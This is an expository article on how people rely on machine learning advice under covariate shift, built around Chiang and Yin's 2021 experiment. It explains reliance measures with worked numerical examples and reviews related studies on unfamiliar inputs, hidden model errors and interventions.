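# How people rely on machine learning models under covariate shift: the Chiang and Yin experiment of 2021

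## What covariate shift is and when relying on a model is appropriate

In 2021 Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin of Purdue University published *You'd Better Stop!*, an experiment on how people use a machine learning model's advice when the cases differ from those the model learned from. People followed the advice more on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, even though the model did worse on the unfamiliar cases. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) describe this result as surprising in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*.

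Whether that was a mistake depends on how well people do on the unfamiliar cases without any help. How much people rely on a model is therefore a separate question from whether they rely on it the right amount.

### Covariate shift

Here, a machine learning model is a program that extracts a rule from past cases with known answers and applies it to new cases. The symbol x stands for everything the model takes in about a case (statisticians call these inputs covariates), and y stands for the correct answer. p(x) describes how often each kind of case turns up, and p(y | x) describes how likely each answer is for a given kind of case. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x) between training and use while p(y | x) stays the same. Its example is a classifier that learned what dogs look like from pictures of dogs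 sitting in front of grass and is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which the right label is still "dog". A case like those in the training data is an in-distribution, or "familiar", input, and a case unlike them is an out-of-distribution, or "unfamiliar", input.

A model can get worse under covariate shift even though the relation between cases and answers, p(y | x), has not changed. A model that had learned this relation perfectly would not get worse. But most models are local approximations, as a lecturer at Carnegie Mellon University explains in notes on why data-mining projects fail. They fit the relation where they had data, and the best fit in one region is usually not the best fit in another. For example, the best straight-line fit to the curve y = x², using only values of x spread evenly between 0 and 1, is y = x − 1/6. In that range the line is never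 off by more than 0.17, but at x = 3 it gives 2.8 when the correct answer is 9.

The same notes write a model's expected error as an average over cases, which in simplified form is

expected error = sum over all x of p(x) × error(x)

where error(x) is how often the model goes wrong on cases of kind x. Under covariate shift, and as long as nobody retrains the model, every error(x) stays where it was. Only the weights p(x) move. The model's average gets worse because more of its work now falls where it was weak all along.

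A change in p(y | x) is a different problem because error(x) itself changes, so a model can start to fail on cases that look ordinary. Google Flu Trends, for example, estimated the prevalence of influenza from people's search queries, and it stopped working because the link between certain searches and having the flu had changed. Under covariate shift, a person deciding whether to take a model's advice can at least treat an unusual case as a warning sign, but a change in p(y | x) may come with no visible sign.

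Real shifts often contain both. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on tabular data (rows of recorded facts, here from the US census and traffic records) from one place or year and tested them on data from another. They split each loss of accuracy into a part due to the change in p(x) and a part due to the change in p(y | x). Among 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, the change in p(y | x) accounted for most of the fall in at least 80%. One model that predicted income lost 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from the change in p(y | x). When the researchers added a column for how well each person speaks English, the loss shrank to 2.1 points. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on which facts are recorded, because a difference that shows up as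 a change in p(y | x) when it is missing from the table can become a change in p(x) once it is included.

To isolate a strong covariate shift, the team had to construct one by training mostly on younger Californians and testing mostly on older ones. Accuracy still fell by 11.2 points, and none of the fall came from a change in p(y | x). They expect such changes to be less common with images and text, since a picture usually contains most of the information needed to label it. Experiments on human reliance often use tabular data, such as the defendants' profiles in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021), so a study of unfamiliar inputs may well also include some change in p(y | x).

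### One model, two mixes of cases

Suppose a bank trains a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan, and almost all of its past applicants were salaried employees. The bank tests the model on some of those applications that it set aside from training, and the model is right on 82% of them. This is the model's held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on data set aside from the same source as the training data. On self-employed applicants, who were rare in the training data, the model is right on 55%.

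In the first year, 90% of applicants are salaried and 10% are self-employed. The model's accuracy is 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 55, or 79%. Then the bank advertises to small businesses, and the mix becomes 30% salaried and 70% self-employed. Accuracy is now 0.3 × 82 + 0.7 × 55, or 63%, although the model and its accuracy on each kind of applicant have not changed.

The loan officer probably knows only the 82%. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) points out that accuracy figures from a particular dataset are an unreliable guide because a model performs differently on out-of-distribution data. But people do act on such figures. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 people predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. Before they had any feedback, those told that the model's accuracy was 90%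 or 95% tended to follow it more than those told 60% or 70% or given no figure, although they all saw identical predictions.

More testing on the same data would not help the bank. The Carnegie Mellon notes describe a student project that built a classifier to label biopsy images as healthy or diseased. The classifier did extremely well in cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out portions of one dataset). It failed on new samples because it had learned the direction of the light, and in the original dataset healthy tissue was lit from the left and diseased tissue from the right.

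### When to follow the model

Reliance is the extent to which a person's final decision follows the model's advice. It describes behaviour, so a person may report little trust in a model and still rely on it. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows the advice where the model is more likely than they are to be right and does not follow it otherwise. Overreliance is following the advice where the person would have done better without it.

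The bank in this example has two loan officers, Ana and Ben. Working alone, each is right on 65% of salaried applicants, but Ana is right on 60% of self-employed applicants and Ben on only 50%. The model is right on 82% of salaried applicants and 55% of self-employed ones. Ana should therefore follow the model on salaried applicants and her own judgement on self-employed ones, while Ben should follow the model on both. With the later mix of 30% salaried and 70% self-employed applicants, their final accuracy is as follows.

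| How the officer uses the model | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 61.5% | 54.5% |
| Follows it on every applicant | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Follows it on salaried applicants only | 66.6% | 59.6% |

The model's accuracy is 27 points lower for self-employed applicants, but that is no reason for Ben to rely on it less. If he became cautious about its predictions for them, as a sensible-sounding warning might lead him to, he would lose 3.5 points of accuracy. Whether a person should rely less on a model that has become less accurate depends on whether it is now worse than the person, and people can also find unfamiliar cases harder.

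Advice matters only when the model and the person disagree, and in a yes-or-no task the one with the higher overall accuracy is right in more of those disagreements. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, and the share of all cases where only the model is right, minus the share where only the person is right, equals the model's accuracy minus the person's, however much their errors overlap. This assumes that the officer can tell nothing more about a case than which group it belongs to. If Ana can recognise particular self-employed applicants whom she tends to misjudge, she should compare accuracies within that smaller group.

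Researchers have often used a simpler standard, under which a person relies on advice appropriately if they accept it when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue against this standard in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, because nobody knows when deciding whether the advice is correct. Under the simpler standard, Ana overrelies whenever she follows the model on one of the 18% of salaried applicants it gets wrong, even though following it was her best choice. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and picks whichever answer, the person's or the model's, has the better expected payoff.

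This separates two kinds of loss. Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. Suppose that Ana's errors and the model's are independent of each other. With the later mix of applicants, about 26% of their disagreements concern salaried applicants, and her best policy is to defer to the model in exactly those disagreements, which gives her an accuracy of 66.6%. If she defers equally often, and so still has no reliance loss, but does so only for self-employed applicants, her accuracy is 60.3%, which is worse than if she ignored the model.

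A reanalysis by Guo and colleagues suggests that discrimination loss can be the larger of the two. They used data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with a model's help. The participants followed the model more than the rational decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of it came from misjudging which of the model's answers to accept.

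### Measuring reliance

Most of the measures require a design in which people answer alone, then see the model's advice, then give a final answer. The first answers also show the person's unaided accuracy on each kind of case, which is needed for the comparison above. Suppose Ana handles 20 applications. At first she agrees with the model on 12 and disagrees on 8. After seeing its advice, she switches to the model's answer on 3 of the 8 and keeps her other answers.

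The **agreement fraction** is the share of final decisions that match the model's advice, here (12 + 3) / 20, or 75%. It can mislead because it includes agreement that the advice didn't cause. If Ana never looked at the advice, and her errors were independent of the model's, her decisions would still match the advice on 60% of salaried applicants and 51% of self-employed ones. A researcher could mistake that gap for caution about unfamiliar cases, when it arises only because Ana and the model are both right less often about self-employed applicants.

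The **switch fraction** is the share of initial disagreements with the model in which the person changed to its answer, here 3 / 8, or 38%. Guo and colleagues define reliance in nearly the same way, as the probability of choosing the model's answer given a disagreement. The switch fraction seems to detect the model's influence better than the agreement fraction does. In the speed-dating experiment, before any feedback, the model's stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in the switch fraction and under 4% of the variation in the agreement fraction. But the switch fraction rests on fewer cases, and the cases people disagree on may differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs for reasons unrelated to the model. It also doesn't distinguish a switch that corrects an error from one that creates an error.

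He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, add two measures to cover that last gap. Relative positive AI reliance is how often the person switched when their first answer was wrong and the model was right. Relative positive self-reliance is how often the person kept their first answer when it was right and the model was wrong. If the model was right in 5 of Ana's 8 disagreements, and she switched on 2 of those and on 1 of the other 3, she scores 2/5 and 2/3. These scores are more informative than the switch fraction, but they are based on outcomes, so the objection from Guo and colleagues applies to them. Ana should always follow the model on salaried applicants, but doing so gives her a self-reliance score of zero.

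For numerical estimates, researchers can use the **weight of advice**, which is how far a person moves towards the model's figure as a share of the distance between the two: (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate). If Ana values a house at 200,000, the model puts it at 240,000, and she settles on 210,000, the weight is 10,000 / 40,000, or 0.25. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's, and erratic when the two are close. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the people adopted the model's figure and the other half ignored it. The weight also doesn't measure whether the person's first estimate or the model's was closer to the true value.

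## The 2021 experiment: design, results and limits

Chiang and Yin presented *You'd Better Stop!* at the Association for Computing Machinery's Web Science conference in 2021. Lai and colleagues report that participants relied on the model more when the inputs were unfamiliar. They do not report the size of the difference, what the task was, or how accurate the participants were on their own.

Participants relied on the model more after the cases changed, which goes beyond a failure to adjust. If they hadn't noticed the change, they would have relied on it about as much as before. Liu and colleagues, who published an experiment on unfamiliar inputs the same year, had predicted that people would agree with a model less on such inputs and be less prone to overtrust it.

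### Did people rely on the model too much?

The answer depends on people's unaided accuracy. Take a yes-or-no task, and suppose that a person switches to the model's answer in a share s of their disagreements, with no knack for picking the right ones. Let h be the person's accuracy alone and m the model's accuracy. Switching in every disagreement would change the person's accuracy by m − h, so switching in a share s of them gives

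final accuracy = h + s × (m − h)

The figures in the table below are made up. The switch fraction rises from 40% on familiar inputs to 60% on unfamiliar ones, while the model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%.

| | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs that people find hard | Unfamiliar inputs that people find no harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Person's accuracy alone | 70% | 50% | 70% |
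| Switch fraction | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Final accuracy | 74% | 56% | 64% |
| Final accuracy with a switch fraction of 40% | 74% | 54% | 66% |

In both unfamiliar columns, people rely more on a model that has become less accurate. The extra reliance raises accuracy by 2 points if people can only guess, and lowers it by 2 points if they are as accurate as they were on familiar inputs.

The formula assumes that people switch indiscriminately. In the last column, a person who switches selectively, and whose errors are independent of the model's, could score anywhere between 42% and 78%, depending on which answers they changed. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) complain in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that research on AI advice often conflates reliance with decision quality.

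When the answer is a number, such as a price, people can also blend the two estimates. If the person's errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the model's, the weight of advice that gives the smallest average squared error is

best weight = H² / (H² + M²)

where H is the person's typical error and M is the model's (each the square root of the average squared error). Suppose that a person valuing familiar houses is typically off by 40,000 and the model by 20,000. The best weight is then 0.8. On unfamiliar houses, the model's typical error doubles to 40,000. If the person's error stays the same, the best weight falls to 0.5. If the person's error also doubles, the best weight remains 0.8, and if it triples, the best weight rises to 0.9. People should therefore give more weight to a model that has become worse if their own errors have grown by a larger factor.

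Some existing experiments record the data needed for this comparison. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes house-price data that Guo and colleagues released in 2025. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses alone and then revised all 12 estimates with a model's help, so the advice on one house could not influence the first estimate for another. If researchers sorted such houses by how closely they resembled the model's training data, they could calculate the best weight to give the model's advice in each group and compare it with the weight people gave it.

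To find out whether people rely too much on a model for unfamiliar inputs, researchers have to count the unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right as well as those it gets wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares people's accuracy before and after misleading advice. On five items with such advice in an art task for non-experts, accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. In a dermatology task for professionals, it fell from 51% to 44%. These losses are real, but following advice always looks like a mistake on items where the advice is bad. In the art task, people who did better on the misleading items tended to do worse on the 19 items where the AI was correct (the correlation was −0.42), which suggests that some of them resisted bad advice by being sceptical of all advice.

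### Why reliance might rise

One explanation is that people found the unfamiliar cases harder and were less confident in their own answers. This could raise reliance even if their attitude to the model stayed the same. Suppose people keep every first answer they feel sure of and switch on half of those they feel unsure of. If they are unsure in 40% of their disagreements with the model over familiar inputs and 80% over unfamiliar ones, the same rule gives switch fractions of 20% and 40%.

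Two papers offer some support for this. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of over 100 papers, notes that a task people find harder may increase their baseline reliance on AI. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) reports that people whose first estimates were further from the truth moved further after seeing an AI's estimate, with a correlation of 0.31. But this correlation is weak evidence, because it concerns the absolute distance people moved. If everyone moved halfway towards a fairly accurate model, those who started further from the truth would move further, even though everyone's weight of advice would be 0.5.

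The explanation also requires people to find the cases hard, and they may not find cases unlike a model's training data hard. For example, people easily recognise a dog in a raincoat, even if a classifier doesn't. If people's low confidence in their own judgment raises their reliance on the model, such a shift should not raise it.

Another possibility is that people had no sign that the inputs had changed. Someone who sees one case at a time, and never sees the training data, may be unable to tell that a case is unusual for the model. People seem able to tell a good model from a poor one in some settings. In the response-shift experiment, which had a training phase to familiarise participants with the AI, people shifted their answers significantly further for a good AI than for a poor one. Under covariate shift, however, the same model is good on some cases and poor on others, and experience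 with familiar cases is little help in judging the rest. Having no sign of the change could explain why reliance didn't fall, but not why it rose.

People may also have carried over trust from the familiar cases. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people's reliance depends on how much the model agrees with them on cases they feel confident about. A run of easy, familiar cases could therefore build trust that persists when the cases change. In one test in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, the quality of the AI's advice dropped partway through. People's performance fell sharply and then partly recovered, as one would expect if they took time to revise their trust. Carried-over trust could increase reliance, rather than just keep it from falling, if trust was still growing when the unfamiliar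 cases arrived. But that would require the familiar cases to come first.

Researchers could test these explanations in a single experiment:

- They could ask for a confidence rating with each first answer. If low confidence is the cause, the difference in reliance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs should mostly disappear among answers that people gave with equal confidence.
- They could show the unfamiliar cases first to a random half of the participants. If carried-over trust is the cause, this half should rely on the model less for those cases than the other half does.
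- They could ask participants to pick out the cases that seem unlike the training data. If people can't do this better than chance, they had no usable sign of the shift.

The meaning of a rise in reliance depends on the measure. If people and the model both become less accurate on unfamiliar inputs, chance agreement will usually fall, so a rise in the agreement fraction would understate the growth in the model's influence. A rise in the switch fraction could come entirely from people being unsure in more of the cases where they disagree with the model, as in the example above.

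### How far the result generalises

Lai, Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that results from a task people find hard may not apply to tasks where people outperform the model, and that a low-stakes task may be a poor setting for studying trust, since participants have little to lose by trusting wrong advice. It is hard to guess how higher stakes would change people's reliance on the model. A loan officer who has to answer for bad loans might check an odd-looking application more carefully than a participant in an online study would, or might defer to the model to have something to blame.

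Participants' prior knowledge also matters. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) used house prices because ordinary people may know something about them and may have already come across price-prediction models, such as the one on the property website Zillow. That knowledge gives people some basis for overruling a model. But people familiar with such models may also trust them before the experiment begins, and changing the order of the cases would not remove that trust.

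There seems to be no direct replication of the 2021 experiment. A useful extension would be to train one model on ordinary homes and another on mansions. Each model's training data would exclude the other kind of house, but most participants would find mansions harder to value whichever model they used. If low confidence drives reliance, people should rely more on both models for mansions. For houses unlike the training data, reliance would then appear to rise with the model trained on ordinary homes and fall with the one trained on mansions.

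## Other experiments on unfamiliar inputs and hidden errors

Liu and colleagues' 2021 experiment on unfamiliar inputs is the closest comparison to Chiang and Yin's. In two of its three tasks, people agreed with the model less on unfamiliar inputs, as the researchers had predicted. Much of this drop in agreement may have had nothing to do with the model's advice, so the result may not contradict Chiang and Yin's, even though it looks like the opposite.

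### Young defendants and short biographies

In one task, participants predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. In another, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five. Liu and colleagues trained a simple linear model for each task, using only defendants aged at least 25 (26 in the reoffending task) or biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were the unfamiliar inputs. The researchers chose these cut-offs to make the model's loss of accuracy as large as possible.

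Each task had 1,296 participants, who judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases each. One group of 216 had no help from the model, so the experiment also measured unaided accuracy.

| Task and cases | People alone | Model alone | Model's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation, older defendants | 60.9% | 68.4% | 7.5 |
| Pretrial violation, young defendants | 55.9% | 55.0% | −0.9 |
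| Reoffending, older defendants | 60.0% | 65.5% | 5.5 |
| Reoffending, young defendants | 54.5% | 56.1% | 1.6 |
| Profession, longer biographies | 63.5% | 84.1% | 20.6 |
| Profession, short biographies | 68.4% | 76.6% | 8.2 |

For young defendants, the model was about as accurate as people, so accuracy depended on which predictions people accepted and hardly at all on how many. For short biographies, the model was still 8 points more accurate than people, even though its own accuracy had dropped. Someone who couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should therefore have followed it every time.

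On familiar cases, people with the model's help were less accurate than the model alone in all three tasks. On young defendants, they were about as accurate as the model, and in a few conditions slightly but not significantly more accurate. On short biographies, they were still significantly less accurate than the model.

People agreed with the model roughly 10 percentage points less often on young defendants than on older ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people recognised that the model was more likely to be wrong about young defendants. But agreement also fell significantly among participants who never saw the model's predictions and so can't have been reacting to them. At least part of the fall therefore occurred because people's own judgments happened to match the model's less often.

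The same problem affects the results on wrong advice. In every condition of the pretrial task, people agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. But for people who worked alone, agreeing with a wrong prediction just means making the same mistake as the model.

Comparing people who saw the predictions while deciding with people who did not is more informative. On unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, those who saw the predictions generally gave the same answer as a wrong prediction more often, so wrong advice did change some answers. In the profession task, people agreed with correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, and on short biographies the gap reached 30 to 40 points in some conditions. People therefore seemed able to tell good advice from bad in this task, but part of the gap is also coincidental,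 because biographies that are easy for the model are often easy for people.

People agreed with the model slightly more often on short biographies than on longer ones. The difference was usually less than 2 points and was significant in only one condition. Liu and colleagues suggest that people turned to the model because they were unsure when they had little text. If so, their doubts were misplaced, since people working alone were more accurate on the short biographies.

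The experiment also tested interactive explanations. Some participants could edit a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see how the prediction changed, while others saw only fixed highlighting of the important features. The interactive version didn't improve accuracy or reduce agreement with wrong predictions, although people in the two defendant tasks found it more useful. In the pretrial task, people who used it were more likely to name age and offence type among the features that had most influenced them, and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three best predictors.

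Some people may not have known how to use the tool. One participant in a pilot study said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Such a tool is also unlikely to help much under covariate shift, because it only shows the rule the model applies. A participant could change a defendant's age from 20 to 30 and see the prediction change, but wouldn't learn that the training data included no 20-year-old defendants, or whether the rule holds at that age.

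### How people judge a model's accuracy

Earlier experiments suggest how people form the expectations they bring to unfamiliar cases. In the speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues, participants made 40 predictions. After the first 20, they saw their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%. The model accuracy that the researchers had stated at the start still affected how much participants followed the model in the last 20 predictions, but less than before.

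In a second experiment, the model scored either 55% or 100% on the first half. The stated accuracy still affected the trust of people who had seen a score of 100%, but hardly affected that of people who had seen 55%. A third experiment found that people trusted the model more after a higher observed score, whatever its stated accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests that people compared the model's score with their own and trusted it more if it had done better, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. In the first experiment, a bonus of only 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

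So people revise their reliance on a model when they see a score, and they seem to make roughly the right comparison. But a score applies only to the mix of cases it was measured on, so the bank's loan officers could not have used the model's first-year score to foresee its fall in accuracy.

People often have no score for a model's accuracy, and Lu and Yin tested what they use instead. In their first experiment, 301 people predicted the outcomes of 20 speed dates that most people feel confident about. The model's predictions matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these dates, depending on the group, but were right on 70% in every group. All groups then saw the same predictions for ten dates that people tend to feel unsure about. People whose model had always matched the majority switched to its answers more often, by about half a standard deviation, than people whose model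 had matched the majority on 40% of the dates. They also agreed more with its wrong answers.

People therefore extended their trust in the model from dates they found easy to dates they found hard. The model was equally accurate on both, so the experiment doesn't measure how much this would harm their decisions if the model were less accurate on the hard dates.

In the second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 dates that the model had been right on 50% or 80% of them. Their reliance then depended on that figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a detectable effect. In the third experiment, 402 people again saw no score, and Lu and Yin varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on cases they felt sure about made people rely on it less if they had mostly agreed with it on other cases they felt sure about, but had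 no detectable effect if they had mostly agreed on cases they were unsure about. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel they lack expertise may therefore not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts one of their few confident judgements.

### Errors on unusual apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people notice a model's error when the case looks odd. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model trained on sales in one New York neighbourhood. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced one-bedroom apartments with two or three bathrooms. Participants could see the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms on screen.

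In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw ten ordinary apartments and then two unusual ones. On the ordinary apartments, the model alone made the smallest errors, people with the model made larger ones, and people without it made the largest. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, this order was reversed. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to a tenth, showed the same pattern.

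Unlike the drop in agreement for young defendants, this is direct evidence of overreliance, because people would have done better without the advice. It comes from a single apartment that the researchers picked because the model was wrong about it, so it doesn't show how often people overrely on models in unusual cases. Still, anyone could have seen that the layout was odd before learning the price, and that was a reason to doubt the model's prediction.

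Showing participants the model's formula, rather than only its predictions, made them worse at correcting the model. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price. This difference disappeared in a third experiment, in which about 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they learned that they would have a model.

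The third experiment also measured the weight of advice. On ordinary apartments, this weight did not differ significantly between a transparent model with two features and an opaque one with eight. It also did not differ significantly when the researchers labelled the opaque model's predictions as a human expert's.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, they showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants' estimates moved further from the model's inflated prices, and the formula no longer made a significant difference. This suggests that people had followed the model partly because they hadn't noticed that the apartment was unusual.

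### Experiments from 2026

Three experiments from 2026 tested people's reliance on systems whose accuracy varies, but none of them tested covariate shift. A change of task is a bigger change than covariate shift, because the question is different. Difficulty also differs from unfamiliarity, since a model may have been trained on thousands of examples of a hard problem, and people may find an input easy even if it is unfamiliar to the model. Low confidence is an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity because a model can have low confidence on a common kind of case whose outcome is hard to predict, and high confidence on a case unlike any in its training data.

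In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do three tasks, in varying order, with what appeared to be one AI assistant, for 7,200 trials in total. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about images. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

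People carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher, or 4 points in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, because a system's performance on one task can be evidence about its performance on another. Under covariate shift the task stays the same, so people would have even more reason to expect the model's past accuracy to continue.

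Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule implies. Suppose someone believes that a model is right 80% of the time and gives this belief as much weight as ten observed cases, and the model then gets six of the next ten cases right. Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to (8 + 6) / 20, or 70%, while a person who makes half the adjustment ends at 75%. The participants adjusted this slowly even though they saw the correct answer after every trial, which people outside a laboratory rarely do.

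People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate and less often when they were confident in themselves. The effect of confidence remained after the researchers accounted for people's beliefs about the AI. It fits one explanation of the 2021 result, that people relied on the model more because unfamiliar cases made them less sure of their own answers.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people's reliance on an AI tool depends on whether it fails at easy or hard tasks. They showed 577 people ten attempts by a tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then named the most they would pay to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

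The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who cared only about the expected payoff and expected the observed success rate to continue would bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. The actual bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20, which is another sign that people adjust too little. But the comparison is rough, because participants wrote their own prompts and may have expected to do better or worse than the examples.

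The average bid was 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, but the difference was not significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more. For covariate shift, it would be more useful to know whether people bid less for the kind of diagram on which they had seen the tool fail, and an average bid can't show that.

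In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini questions that tested expert knowledge, factual accuracy, and the ability to read long documents and detect deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, its accuracy was 37.7%, and people working alone scored 28.4%. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose to 38.3%, which is above the model's score by less than one question out of the 122 in the test.

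People improved mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct and by a non-significant 5.3 points where the suggestions were incorrect. If they had ignored the model's suggestions because its confidence was low, their accuracy would have stayed at 28.4%.

Overruling the model could have helped on only 8.9% of the main set of questions, where people were right and the model was wrong. The model's confidence was little use for finding these questions, because Xu and colleagues found that it was distributed similarly over correct and incorrect answers.

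### Where the results agree and clash

In the experiments that gave people a score or let them watch the system succeed and fail, people relied less on the system when it performed worse. This is consistent with the 2021 result, because a person can respond sensibly to a model's overall record and still not realize that it is weak on one kind of case. Feedback on unfamiliar cases might help, but it often comes late. A bank, for instance, may wait years to learn whether a self-employed applicant repays.

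Chiang and Yin found that people relied on the model more on unfamiliar inputs, while Liu and colleagues found that people agreed with the model less on young defendants. This is the clearest conflict between the findings, and the difference in how the studies measured reliance could explain it. Participants in the defendant tasks didn't give an answer before seeing the model's prediction, so there is no switch fraction to separate the model's influence from coincidental agreement.

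The experiment allows an approximate test of whether the model influenced people more on unfamiliar cases, as in the 2021 experiment. For each age group, one could take the agreement fraction among people who saw the predictions and subtract the fraction among people who worked alone. A larger difference for young defendants would indicate more influence on unfamiliar cases. The reoffending task offers weak evidence of this. Agreement was significantly lower for young defendants among people who worked alone, but not in two of the three conditions in which people saw the predictions. The evidence is weak because the gap between a significant and a non-significant result may be due to chance.

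Participants in these experiments may also have known different things. Liu and colleagues describe Chiang and Yin's experiment as a study of people who are aware of the shift. If that is right, participants knew the inputs had changed, but may have failed to reduce their reliance because they didn't know what the change meant for the model's accuracy. In the apartment experiments, participants could see the sign that an input was unusual, but many seem to have overlooked it.

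Differences in difficulty don't easily explain the conflict. If people rely on a model more when they find cases hard, they should have relied on it more for young defendants, whom they judged less accurately than older ones, and less for short biographies, which they judged more accurately than longer ones. Instead, they agreed with the model less on young defendants and more on short biographies. But accuracy is only a rough measure of how confident people felt, and agreement is only a rough measure of how much they relied on the model.

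Following the model hurt people in the apartment experiments but helped them in the study by Xu and colleagues. The results differ because people working alone priced the one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment better than the model did, but did worse than the model on the questions where its confidence was low. Advice to distrust the model whenever a case looks unusual or the model's confidence is low would have helped people price the apartment but lowered their scores on the questions.

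## Experiments with warnings, training and displays of a model's limits

An intervention can make people rely on a model less without improving their decisions. To improve decisions under covariate shift, it has to make people treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently, so that they reject more bad advice and still accept good advice. The message about the odd layout in the apartment experiments had roughly this effect for one apartment. Researchers have since tested warnings about individual cases, warnings about AI in general, training, and figures for how reliable each prediction is.

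### Adjusting a model's predictions

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Warnings and Endorsements*, studied how people correct a model's numerical predictions. In their framework, a person starts from the model's prediction and adjusts it for the model's bias, which is its expected error on that kind of case. The best adjustment is larger for outliers (inputs unlike the training data) than for inliers (inputs like it). The researchers predicted that people would adjust naively, making adjustments too similar for the two kinds of input.

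Suppose a model trained to predict house prices from data on ordinary homes undervalues ordinary homes by 10,000 on average and mansions by 100,000 on average. The figures below are made up and assume equal numbers of ordinary homes and mansions.

| What the person does | Added for ordinary homes | Added for mansions | Average distance from the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts ideally | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
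| Adjusts naively | 40,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| Adjusts naively, but trusts the model less on everything | 70,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Adjusts naively, but corrects fully for mansions | 40,000 | 100,000 | 15,000 |

The naive person trusts the model too little on ordinary homes and too much on mansions. Their average adjustment is 55,000, which is correct, so a researcher who looked only at overall reliance would miss both errors. Trusting the model less on every home would correct their over-reliance on mansions but worsen their under-reliance on ordinary homes.

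In the first experiment, conducted online, some participants saw a mix of inliers and outliers, while others saw only one kind. Those who saw the mix ended up 143% to 176% further from the optimal prediction, or about 2.4 to 2.8 times as far.

Ignorance about outliers can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw only outliers did much better. People seem to have trouble changing their adjustment from one case to the next. This matters in practice because a shift rarely replaces every familiar case. The bank in the earlier example still gets 30% of its applications from salaried employees after the mix changes.

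Naive adjusting would explain why people fail to rely less on a model when an input is unfamiliar, but not why they relied on it more in Chiang and Yin's 2021 experiment.

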